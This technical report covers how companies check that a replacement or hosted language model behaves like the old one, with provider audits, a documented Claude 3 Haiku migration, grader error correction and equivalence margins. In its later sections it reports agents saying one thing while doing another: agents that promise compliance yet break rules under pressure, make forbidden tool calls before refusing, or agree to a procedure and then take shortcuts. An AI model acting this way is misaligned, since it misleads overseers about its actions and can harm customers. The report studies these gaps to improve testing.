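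These audits mainly compare the wording of answers, which can lead to false accusations. Many hosts add hidden instructions to each request, and this changes the wording even when the model is the one advertised. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and found that 44% departed from the model's official input format. They therefore designed AgentProv to test which tools a model chooses.

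AgentProv gives a model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendars. Models turn out to have stable preferences among them. The audit uses 20 such tasks and asks each one 50 times, in random tool order, on both the suspect service and a trusted reference. It then adds up the squared differences:

T = Σ (share on the reference − share on the suspect)²

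The sum covers every tool in every task, and each share is a fraction of all 1,000 answers. If the reference picks one calendar 35 times and another 15 times, while the suspect picks them 20 and 30 times, this task adds 0.015² + 0.015², or 0.00045, to T. To test whether T is larger than chance would produce, the audit shuffles the answers between the two services 1,000 times and recalculates T each time. It rejects the suspect if the real T is higher than 95% of the shuffled values.

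The audit distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small open-weight models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Wang and colleagues also added harmless system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a request, to five models. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 tests, while two methods that compare text did so in 10 and 8 of the 15. On nine OpenRouter endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, while the text methods accepted one and two. The models those endpoints were running are unknown, so this result can't show which method was right. A full audit takes 1,000 requests and usually costs less than a dollar.

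AgentProv tests for a difference, as the FDA's early test for generics did, so a small audit can pass a host that serves a different model. With 5 repetitions per task instead of 50, AgentProv missed about a third of the pairs of different models.

The audit also has trouble detecting partial substitution. A service that answered half its requests with GPT-4o and half with GPT-4o-mini passed. The audit would probably also have missed Anthropic's routing fault, which affected 16% of requests at its worst and left the model unchanged.

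Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, try to deal with such intermittent faults by reporting two numbers for each host. For the first, which they call average fidelity loss, they choose 12 short contexts and ask the host for the next token 50 times in each. They compare the answers with the reference model's probabilities using a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

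D = Σ q × ln(q / p)

Here q is the host's share of a given answer and p is the reference's. A host that matches the reference exactly scores 0, apart from a small chance error that the method subtracts. If the reference splits evenly between two answers and the host splits 80 to 20, D is about 0.19.

The auditors tested DeepSeek's official service against itself and six other services offering the same model. The official service scored −0.0007, while the others scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and all six differed significantly from the reference. For the second number, extreme fidelity loss, the host writes 20 texts of 500 tokens each, and the auditors measure how much more or less surprising each text is to the reference model than the model's own writing would be. Most texts from StreamLake were very close to the reference, and its median deviation was the lowest of all seven services. But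 its worst texts deviated more than those of every service except DigitalOcean.

The study is less informative about harm. Neither number was closely related to scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions. DigitalOcean, the host with the largest extreme deviations, passed 82.6% of the shortest quarter of tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, but only 13.6% of the longest. However, long tasks are usually harder, and DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison service did not grow steadily with length. Wu and colleagues also ran the audit and the benchmark at different times, and they present a link between the two sets of results only as a possibility.

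Both audits can detect signs that a company isn't getting the model it pays for. Neither sets a margin for acceptable differences, so a rejection could result from a cheap substitute or from a harmless difference in how a host rounds numbers. A shop using either audit would still need to test refund decisions, whether the host passed or failed.

### Checks that could have caught these changes

For each change, a useful check would have had to measure the behaviour that changed, use an equivalence margin based on the harm, and continue sampling after release. The table sketches what such checks could look like for the refund shop. They are proposals, and none of the providers has tested them in this form.

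| Type of change | What to measure | Where to set the margin | How to keep sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, as in GPT-4o | How often a confident but false claim turns a correct refusal into a refund | By the cost of the extra refunds | Repeat the same pairs of requests every day |
| Routing fault, as in Claude | The share of episodes that go badly wrong | By the number of customers the shop can afford to fail | Send test episodes through the live service at different hours |
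| Lost reasoning, as in Claude Code | Repeated or contradictory steps after a pause | Near zero for payments | Include conversations that resume after an hour or more |
| Poor hosting, as with K2 | Whether the tool, amount and recipient are correct | Tight for payments, looser for look-ups | Test each host separately, and again after it updates its software |

Testing for a specific symptom can require much less data than measuring overall accuracy. Suppose a fault puts foreign characters into 1% of replies, which never happened before, and makes those replies wrong. The shop has an 80% chance of seeing at least one such reply in about 160 test requests. If it measures only the share of correct decisions, which falls from 90% to 89%, it needs about 5,700 requests for the same chance of a significant result. But somebody has to think of the symptom first, so the shop still needs to measure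 overall accuracy too.

Daily tests also produce false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, the shop will get one about every 20 days even when nothing has changed, and staff will soon start ignoring the alarms. The shop could use a stricter threshold for the general score and repeat the test before acting, but treat any payment to the wrong person as an alarm.

The shop also needs to decide in advance what to do when an alarm is real. It can't undo a provider's change itself, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o. It could switch to a second model or host if it has already tested the agent there. Until it is ready to switch, it could lower the $200 limit so that more refunds need a person's approval.

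## A documented migration: Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku

Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, one of its small models, on 20 April 2026 after 60 days' notice. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public GitHub code for changes that moved software off retired models. Of the 218 changes Kim found for Claude 3 Haiku, 86% came after the shutdown. Across all providers, only 8% of the changes altered a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or test suite.

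Verint prepared more carefully. Casey and colleagues tested 11 candidates against Claude 3 Haiku while it was still available and published enough figures for outsiders to check the decision.

### The system and the six steps

Verint's system mainly helps contact-centre staff answer customers' questions. It handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions for dozens of large companies. The software finds relevant passages in a client's documents, and the model writes an answer from them, with citations. The model must return its answer in XML and set a flag if the passages don't contain the answer.

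Verint chose the replacement in six steps:

1. Pick candidates that have passed internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability.
2. Drop any that cannot reliably produce the required format.
3. On each test set, count how often each model says it doesn't know, and compare its correctness with the incumbent's.
4. Drop any candidate with significantly more "don't know" answers, significantly slower replies or a measurable fall in correctness on any test set.
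5. Check the style of the answers, try to fix problems by changing the prompt, and test again.
6. Choose models that together cover every region and file type, using price and quality to decide between them.

The steps don't include checking how long a candidate will remain available. According to Kim, Anthropic shut down one candidate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on its own service in October 2025, six months before it shut down Claude 3 Haiku. Cloud hosts can keep a model longer, but a company that doesn't check the shutdown date may soon have to migrate again.

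The main results come from 200 questions in HotpotQA, a public test set, and a smaller internal set about customer-service documents. Casey and colleagues say the internal set has 51 questions, but their percentages fit a set of 94 (a "don't know" rate of 1.06%, for example, is 1 in 94). The table shows the estimated change in correctness compared with Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

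| Candidate | Internal set | HotpotQA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Not compared | Not compared | Dropped: unreliable XML |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Dropped: correctness |
| Nova Lite | 0.7 (−4.75 to 6.36) | 2.4 (−1.88 to 6.78) | Dropped: correctness |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.6 (−4.75 to 5.97) | 3.4 (−0.68 to 7.61) | Dropped: correctness |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | 7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Dropped: too slow |
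| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | 5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) | Dropped: style |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | 8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Finalist |
| Nova Pro | 5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | 6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) | Finalist |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | 5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) | Finalist |
| Nova 2 Lite | 4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | 4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for file processing |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | 6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as main model |

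Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a median of 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to answer, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for Claude 3 Haiku. Qwen3-32B had style faults in 7.5% of its answers to the 94 internal-set questions with reasoning on and 2.1% with it off. That difference, about seven answers versus two, is weak evidence, but Verint lost little by acting on it because Qwen3-32B without reasoning was still a candidate.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best correctness, but it was available in only one of the four non-US regions the paper lists. Qwen3-32B was available in all four at the lowest price but could not process files, so Verint chose Nova 2 Lite for file processing and replaced one model with two.

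Verint set no limit on some large changes in behaviour. Nova Pro's median HotpotQA answer was 18 words long, compared with about 108 for the incumbent, and it still reached the final. Verint also prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer, but step 4 stops a candidate only if such replies become more common. It should also limit how far they can fall. On the internal set, they fell from 11.7% with the incumbent to 3.2% with Qwen3-32B, and Casey and colleagues don't report how many of the newly answered questions Qwen3-32B got right.

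### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Marking every answer by hand would have taken too long, so Verint used a grader, a language model that marks another model's answers as correct or incorrect. To measure the grader's mistakes, three assessors marked a random sample of 146 answers without seeing the grader's marks. Verint then dropped a third test set, SQuAD, because the sample from it contained too few wrong answers.

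A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it passes. On the internal set, Verint's best grader passed 37 of 40 correct answers and 5 of 14 wrong ones. Casey and colleagues' Bayesian method in effect adds one pass and one fail to each group, which gives a TPR of 38/42 (0.905) and an FPR of 6/16 (0.375).

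The share of answers that the grader passes is therefore a mixture:

measured = true × TPR + (1 − true) × FPR

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

true = (measured − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to graders and add confidence intervals in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The grader passed 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers on the internal set, so the corrected figure is (0.819 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375), or 83.8%. For Nova Lite, the figure falls from 66.3% to 54.3%. The correction widens the gap between the two models from 15.6 points to 29.4, because the grader passes many wrong answers and this makes the uncorrected gap too small.

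*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the grader does better than guessing. Verint also tried a "relevance" score from the test suite RAGAS, but the score passed about 81% of the correct answers and 81% of the wrong ones, so no correction can recover information from it.

Casey and colleagues used a nonstandard correction that assumes each answer has an even chance of being correct before grading. Under that assumption, an answer that the grader passes has a 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375), or 71%, chance of being correct, and one that it fails has a 13% chance. Averaging these chances gives 60.8% for Qwen3-32B and 51.6% for Nova Lite, after allowing for uncertainty in the two rates. Qwen3-32B still ranks higher, but its lead of 9.2 points is less than a third of the standard estimate. The even-odds assumption also fits Verint's data poorly,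 since the assessors found 40 of the 54 internal-set answers (74%) correct.

Either way, the FPR of 0.375 is based on only 14 wrong answers, and its 90% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.58. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a similar grader, a 95% interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 hand-marked answers, even with unlimited test questions.

Verint also assumed that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can reverse which model appears better. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But one grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and the standard correction, using the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

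Verint's grader was far more accurate than Fiedler's and could check answers against the source text, so a reversal that large is unlikely. But smaller errors could still matter. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time, and the grader passes 30% of the incumbent's wrong answers but 45% of the candidate's. Applying the standard correction with the average of those two rates would make the candidate appear 7 points better. Verint's sample was too small to rule this out, with only four or five internal-set answers from each model.

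### How the margin changes the result

Under Step 4, Verint should drop a model if there is a "measurable decrease" in correctness. In practice, Verint dropped every model whose 90% interval included any loss. This amounts to a margin of zero, so a candidate could pass only if the results showed it was better than the incumbent. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass only about 5% of the time on each test set, however many questions Verint used.

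A different rule would have kept two of the three models that Verint dropped for correctness:

| Rule, applied to both test sets | Nova Micro | Nova Lite | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop only if the whole interval is below zero | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Non-inferiority, 5-point margin | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Non-inferiority, 3-point margin | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Zero margin, as Verint applied it | Fails | Fails | Fails |

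The top row follows the most natural reading of step 4. It gives the same results here as a 5-point margin, but with fewer questions, even Nova Micro might pass. The FDA's early test for generic drugs had the same flaw.

If each chat contains one question, a 5-point margin allows up to 265,000 more wrong answers a month. That may be too many, even though staff can catch some of them.

The margin also means little unless the correction method is specified. Nova Lite's interval of −4.75 to 6.36 is on a scale compressed by the assumption of even odds. Rescaled to match the standard correction, the interval runs from roughly −16 to +21, which is far too wide to pass the 5-point test. A company should therefore set the correction method together with the margin.

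Verint could use a strict rule because five candidates still passed every step. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that their small test sets may have eliminated some models unnecessarily. A company with only one affordable candidate would need more test questions or a justified margin above zero.

### Adapting the prompt to the new model

Verint had developed its prompt for Claude 3 Haiku, so Casey and colleagues tried to improve it for the new models. They report the results for Nova 2 Lite. Two versions followed Amazon's prompting advice. Both put key instructions in capitals, and one also asked for evidence from the text. An Amazon tool wrote a third. The last two came from MIPROv2, a program that generates prompts and keeps those that score best on training questions. The table compares each version with the original prompt on the same model.

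| Prompt | Internal set | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | 1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| Capitals and evidence | 2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |
| Amazon's tool | 2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| MIPROv2, trained on word overlap | 8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| MIPROv2, trained on the grader's verdicts | 6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |

The MIPROv2 prompts clearly helped on the internal set but not on HotpotQA, even though their training questions came from HotpotQA. They also raised the "don't know" rate on the internal set from 2.1% to between 6.4% and 7.5%. For half of the training questions, Verint had deliberately supplied the wrong source text and made "I don't know" the right answer, which probably explains the increase. Verint may like that trade-off, but the prompts changed the agent's behaviour as well as improving its correctness.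 The paper concludes that the original prompt transferred surprisingly well.

Rewriting prompts helped more at Tursio, whose software turns questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, and it sometimes left out the sorting that a phrase like "last three months" implies. After Tursio rewrote the prompts to spell out such rules, GPT-4.1 passed every test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Tursio keeps revising prompts until the tests pass.

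The difference between the two companies may come from their tasks, since one wrong column name breaks a database query, while a good answer to a customer can take many forms. For the refund agent, the approach that takes the least work is to test the old prompt first and rewrite it only if the candidate fails. The shop should then test any new prompt on requests that nobody used in writing it.

### When the grader is replaced too

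Verint's grader ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic shut down on 15 June 2026, eight weeks after Claude 3 Haiku, according to Kim's list of retirements. Any company that uses a commercial model as a grader will eventually have to replace the grader too.

A new version of a grader may score quite differently from the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three open-weight models the same instructions and the same pool of machine-learning research proposals to score. They wanted to test the common assumption that newer graders are stricter, and found three different changes:

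| New version | Change in scores | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | About a third of a standard deviation more lenient | Adjust the scores |
| Gemma 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Do not use it |

Mistral's written reasons still fitted each proposal, so someone who read a few of them might not have noticed a problem. With the new version, a pipeline that selected the top 30% of proposals would have replaced 59% of its selection. The new version accounted for 14 percentage points of that turnover. The rest also occurred when an unchanged version scored the proposals twice.

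Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on a small set of proposals of known quality before a new grader goes into use. It tests whether the scores still vary, then whether the ranking holds, and finally whether only the general level of the scores has moved. A larger sample confirmed the check's diagnoses for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Zhang and Yang set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, so it needs testing on more models.

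An accuracy score alone is less informative. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring versions of MiniMax's models as graders and found no significant difference in nine tests, which does not establish that the versions are interchangeable. It also found that combining several graders' votes has limited benefit because the graders tend to make the same mistakes. Casey and colleagues had suggested using a mixture of models to remedy bias in a single grader.

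Drug laboratories face the same problem, since a bioequivalence study is only as reliable as the method that measures the drug in the blood. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022) requires full validation of a new method and partial validation of a modified one. Partial validation can range from a single check of accuracy and precision to a nearly full validation. If a study combines data from two methods or two laboratories, the guideline also requires a cross-validation to show how their results relate.

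A company could apply the same rules to graders, although this is a proposal, not an existing standard. A small edit to the grader's prompt would need a partial validation on the hand-marked answers. A new grader model would need a cross-validation, in which the old and new graders mark the same stored answers. The human marks can be reused, so the main cost would be running the new grader.

The company should also save the incumbent's answers, because it can't produce new ones after the provider shuts the model down. Without them, it might compare the old grader's marks for the incumbent with a new grader's marks for the candidate. Suppose the new grader passes 50% of wrong answers instead of 37.5%. A model that is right 75% of the time would then appear to gain about 3 points without having improved, and 3 points is the refund shop's whole margin.

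Unlike Verint, laboratories can add a known amount of a drug to blank plasma and make as many reference samples as they need. Verint's assessors had to agree on what counted as correct, and they sometimes disagreed or misread the source. A company could deliberately write wrong answers to enlarge its sample, but these may be easier to spot than real mistakes.

A grader can also change between migrations without announcement. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of human-marked items. Changes to the product cannot affect those items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the grader has changed. When Li switched the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs.

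### What Verint's tests left out

Verint's system answers questions and takes no actions, so the migration provides no evidence about payments, permissions or mistakes that build up over many steps. Staff can usually ignore a bad answer, but a refund agent may already have paid the money by the time they notice the mistake.

Verint's tests had gaps that matter even for answering questions. The system supports several languages, but Verint tested only English. For the others, it relied on the number of languages in the models' training and on published translation results. The tests were also too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a harmful kind of answer never appeared in response to the 200 HotpotQA questions, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 80,000 chats a month. Casey and colleagues report no results from after the switch, so their paper doesn't show whether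 the new models did as well with real customers.

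## Agents that keep their rules and memory while the model changes

Verint's old prompt worked surprisingly well with a new model, but an agent keeps more than its prompt when its model changes. The refund agent also keeps a description of its role, standing rules and notes on customers. Companies usually give all of this to the new model and expect the agent to behave as before. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does.

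### One persona and one memory on three models

Three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, received the same two texts. The first was a persona describing a company assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and explains its reasoning. The second was a short memory of three occasions when the agent had refused to cut corners, including one when a manager asked it to skip a verification step.

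The tasks came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace dilemmas in 12 regulated domains. Its creators had used its 3,364 items to compare 22 models, but not to study what happens when an agent moves from one model to another. Kang and colleagues took one scenario from each domain and wrote eight versions of it, making 96 items in all. Some versions put no pressure on the agent. Others added a deadline, pressure from a manager, or an argument that the rule didn't apply. Half the versions also contained an explicit order to comply.

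In each run, the researchers first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it the scenario with a list of options and finally challenged its choice. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and checked the choices against PACT's list of compliant options.

Each model ran every item five times in each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. The first condition included the persona and memory, and the second repeated the first in a new session to measure chance variation. The third left out the persona and memory but kept PACT's own rules. The fourth added a note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not. The table gives compliance after the final challenge, with differences in percentage points and 95% intervals.

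| | Gemma | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with persona and memory | 97.1% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| Difference between the two sessions | −0.8 (−2.5 to 0.8) | 0.2 (−2.9 to 3.1) | −0.5 (−3.4 to 2.3) |
| Effect of persona and memory | 5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) | 1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |
| Effect of the added note | −1.4 (−3.5 to 0.7) | −0.6 (−3.5 to 2.1) | 1.5 (−1.3 to 4.3) |

Gemma's compliance rate was 3.3 points higher than GLM's (0.7 to 6.2) and 2.5 points higher than DeepSeek's (0.1 to 5.3). GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points (−1.8 to 3.5). Kang and colleagues conclude that whether an agent keeps its behaviour depends on the pair of models.

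Gemma was the only model that the persona and memory clearly helped, and this changed the ranking. Without them, Gemma complied in about 91% of runs, the lowest of the three, and GLM in 94%. A company that compared the bare models would have expected compliance to fall by almost 3 percentage points if it moved from GLM to Gemma, when with the stored texts it would have risen by 3.3. Some of the gap between the bare models may be chance, but the reversal is a good reason to test a candidate with the agent's own stored state.

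### "No drift" is not equivalence

Kang and colleagues count a difference as drift only if its 95% interval excludes zero and it is larger than the difference between two sessions of the same model. GLM and DeepSeek therefore passed because the study found no significant difference between them, which is how generic drugs once passed the FDA's early test. An equivalence test (TOST) normally uses a 90% interval, which for this pair would run from roughly −1.5 to +2.9 points. The pair would fail with a 2-point margin and narrowly pass with a 3-point margin.

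The study was too small to test equivalence within a 2-point margin. By the same calculation, each of the three models would have failed an equivalence test against a repeat of itself. If two models both break the rules in 5.5% of runs, the test needs about 2,200 independent runs of each for an 80% chance that they pass, and the study had 480 per model in each condition.

A company that only wants to avoid a fall in compliance can use a non-inferiority test, whose result depends on which model replaces which. At a 2-point margin, DeepSeek could replace GLM, because the data rule out a loss of more than about 1.5 points, but GLM could not replace DeepSeek, because it might be 2.9 points worse. Gemma could replace either, although Kang and colleagues count both swaps as drift.

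All these intervals may be too narrow, because the 480 runs cover only 96 items based on 12 scenarios. Each item contributes about one point to the score, so the gap between Gemma and GLM could come from three items that GLM always fails and Gemma always passes.

The results are also uncertain because Kang and colleagues left out 80 runs, 60 of them GLM's, in which the grader couldn't determine the final choice. If all of GLM's unclear answers in the main condition were violations, its compliance would be about 90–91% instead of 93.8%. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the grader may have been biased towards some models, and they report no human check of its marks.

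The multiple-choice format is also a limitation, because a model that picks "complete the verification first" from a list may still skip the verification when it has to carry out the steps itself.

### Absolute and relative margins

Moving from Gemma to GLM lowered compliance by only 3.3 percentage points, from 97.1% to 93.8%, but it more than doubled the violation rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%. A company that sets a margin for a rare failure has to decide whether to limit the absolute or the relative change.

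An absolute margin limits the difference between two rates in percentage points, while a relative margin limits their ratio. The 80–125% rule for generic drugs is a relative margin, but applying it to compliance rates would achieve very little. GLM's compliance rate is 96.6% of Gemma's, well within the limits, even though its violation rate is 214% of Gemma's. For rare failures, a relative margin should therefore apply to the failure rate.

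The table compares two possible margins for the refund agent. One allows 3 percentage points more violations, and the other allows 1.5 times as many.

| Incumbent's violation rate | Highest rate allowed by the 3-point margin | Highest rate allowed by the 1.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 30% |
| 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.15% |

If the incumbent breaks a rule in 1 of 1,000 episodes, the candidate can break it up to 31 times as often and still be within the 3-point margin. The relative margin is too generous when the incumbent already breaks the rule often. The shop can avoid both problems by requiring the candidate to stay within both margins.

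Testing a ratio works much like the test for generic drugs. The shop takes the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error for rare failures is approximately

SE = √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the numbers of failures by the two models. Gemma had about 14 violations and GLM about 29, so the standard error is 0.33 and the 90% interval for the ratio is about 1.3 to 3.7. DeepSeek had about 26 violations, and the interval for GLM's rate divided by DeepSeek's is 0.7 to 1.8. GLM might therefore break the rules up to 80% more often than DeepSeek, even though the study found no drift between them.

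The ratio's precision depends on the number of failures, not the number of episodes. If the candidate's true failure rate is the same as the incumbent's, the shop needs about 75 failures from each model to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is below 1.5. That takes 1,250 episodes per model at a failure rate of 6%, and 75,000 at 0.1%. If the incumbent never fails in the test, the shop cannot calculate the ratio. For harms this rare, it can instead set an absolute ceiling on the failure rate and use the rule of three to check the candidate against it.

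### How the choice of test changes the result

Gemma's good result on PACT may not hold in another workplace. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked 12 models to choose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation covered the purchase, but the certified suppliers charged almost twice as much as the others. Average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance.

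Gemma 4 31B was among the weaker models. It always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty. It complied in 48% of runs when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and in 32% when the prompt just said that the regulation existed. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, and the agent had no persona like the one that helped Gemma on PACT. The two studies don't contradict each other, but a company should be wary of choosing a model for its rank on either test.

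The toner experiment also shows that an unsuitable test can make very different models look equivalent. With the plain command and no mention of a fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time, including Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. When the small fine was added, Qwen still complied every time, but Gemini complied only 34% of the time. At the other extreme, all 12 models complied 9% of the time or less when the rule was softly worded, the fine was small and an employee had an urgent deadline. A company that ran only the easy version, even thousands of times, could wrongly conclude that Gemini can safely replace Qwen. To avoid this, it should include cases hard enough that the incumbent sometimes fails, but not so hard that every model nearly always fails.

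A stricter instruction won't necessarily fix a weak candidate model. Okamoto and colleagues added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user requests. The instruction raised compliance by 76 points for Grok 4.1 Fast but only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash, averaged over nine kinds of pressure.

### Promises and tool calls

All three models in the study by Kang and colleagues expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the persona and memory. Their average ratings were between 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5. Because the models' answers were nearly the same, they could not predict which model would break the rules more often. A more specific question might have been more predictive, but the researchers didn't try one.

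Models' descriptions of their own habits are not much more useful. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 habits, such as when an agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions, across 4,644 runs of everyday tasks by 18 models. A model's own account matched its most common behaviour on only about half of these habits.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, found a similar mismatch in public records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. After adjusting for the task and the harness, they identified six traits that stay with the model, such as how much it plans. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire were almost unrelated to these traits, with an average correlation of 0.11. The study suggests that some habits will change when the model is replaced, even if the harness stays the same.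 It doesn't show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model, because the researchers kept only features that differ between models.

A company might try to train these habits into the candidate. When Song and colleagues trained one model on records of another model's work, the trained model kept much of its original profile. Prompts changed some habits easily and others hardly at all.

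The gap between words and actions is more dangerous when the agent has tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models improper requests in simulated workplaces and counted the runs in which a model refused the request in its final message after making a forbidden tool call. Even when the models were instructed to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs (about 5%), and every model did it at least a few times. A test that checked only the final messages would have marked those runs as safe.

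Some of these models may have looked up the data and then refused to reveal it. That is less serious than disclosing the data, but if a tool call makes a payment, refusing afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. The experiment also used mock tools that returned data to anyone, whereas a real system might have blocked the call.

The study also shows that counting forbidden calls alone can be misleading. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. But it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. A candidate model for the refund agent that rarely used the payment tool would make few wrong payments, but many customers would not get their refunds. The shop therefore needs to measure both how often the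 agent pays and how often it pays correctly.

Instructions about procedure have the same problem. In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was told to open files one at a time. It agreed in all ten sessions, but the tool log showed that it took a shortcut each time. The experiments used older models, so the rates are probably out of date.

Written explanations are still worth keeping. In the toner experiment, the agent mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations, so a person reading its messages could have noticed most of them. The share without any mention was as high as 7.4% for Mistral Small, one of the more compliant models overall. The shop should therefore count failures from the tool calls and use the explanations to investigate them.

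### Whether the new model can use the old memory

Kang and colleagues wrote their agent's memory themselves, and it had only three entries. A working agent may have months of notes written by the old model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tests what happens when another model takes over such notes.

They created 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from its training, and the researchers could mark them exactly without a grader. The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were much smaller than most models in commercial agents. Goyal and Ray compared four ways of storing a history:

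- The full transcript, which the model reads every time.
- Excerpts from the transcript, which a search program selects for each question.
- Notes in ordinary language, in which a model summarises the history.
- Records with fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, which a model fills in.

The model that writes the memory affects only the notes and the fixed records. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly before a swap, after a swap with the old memory, and with memory the new model wrote.

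| Memory and swap | Old model, own memory | New model, old memory | New model, own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, Llama to Qwen | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Notes, Qwen to Llama | 47.2% | 47.5% | 37.6% |
| Fixed records, Llama to Qwen | 84.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed records, Qwen to Llama | 98.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Goyal and Ray found that Qwen did 13.3 points worse with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama did 9.9 points better with Qwen's. With fixed records, it made almost no difference which model had written them. Averaged over both directions, the loss from swapping notes was small, and a later check placed that average within 5 points of zero. An equivalence test on the average would therefore have hidden two large changes in opposite directions.

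A company replacing a model will also want to compare the first two columns, which show what users would notice on the day of the swap. With notes, accuracy falls by 3.7 points when Qwen replaces Llama and barely changes when Llama replaces Qwen. The quality of the notes seems to depend mostly on which model wrote them. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence, while Llama's kept only 64.5% despite taking up more space.

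An agent that moved from Qwen to Llama would therefore do as well as before while it relied on Qwen's notes, but its accuracy might slowly drop towards 38% as Llama added its own. Although Goyal and Ray did not test a mixture of old and new notes, the risk is serious enough that a company should also test the candidate model with notes it has written itself.

Fixed records don't protect an agent from a weaker model either. Replacing Qwen with Llama lowered the score by 14 points because Llama was worse at answering from the records, which were just as usable as before. The format also suited this experiment unusually well, since the researchers designed the fields around the events in the histories. Other information, such as a customer's complaint, might not fit into any field.

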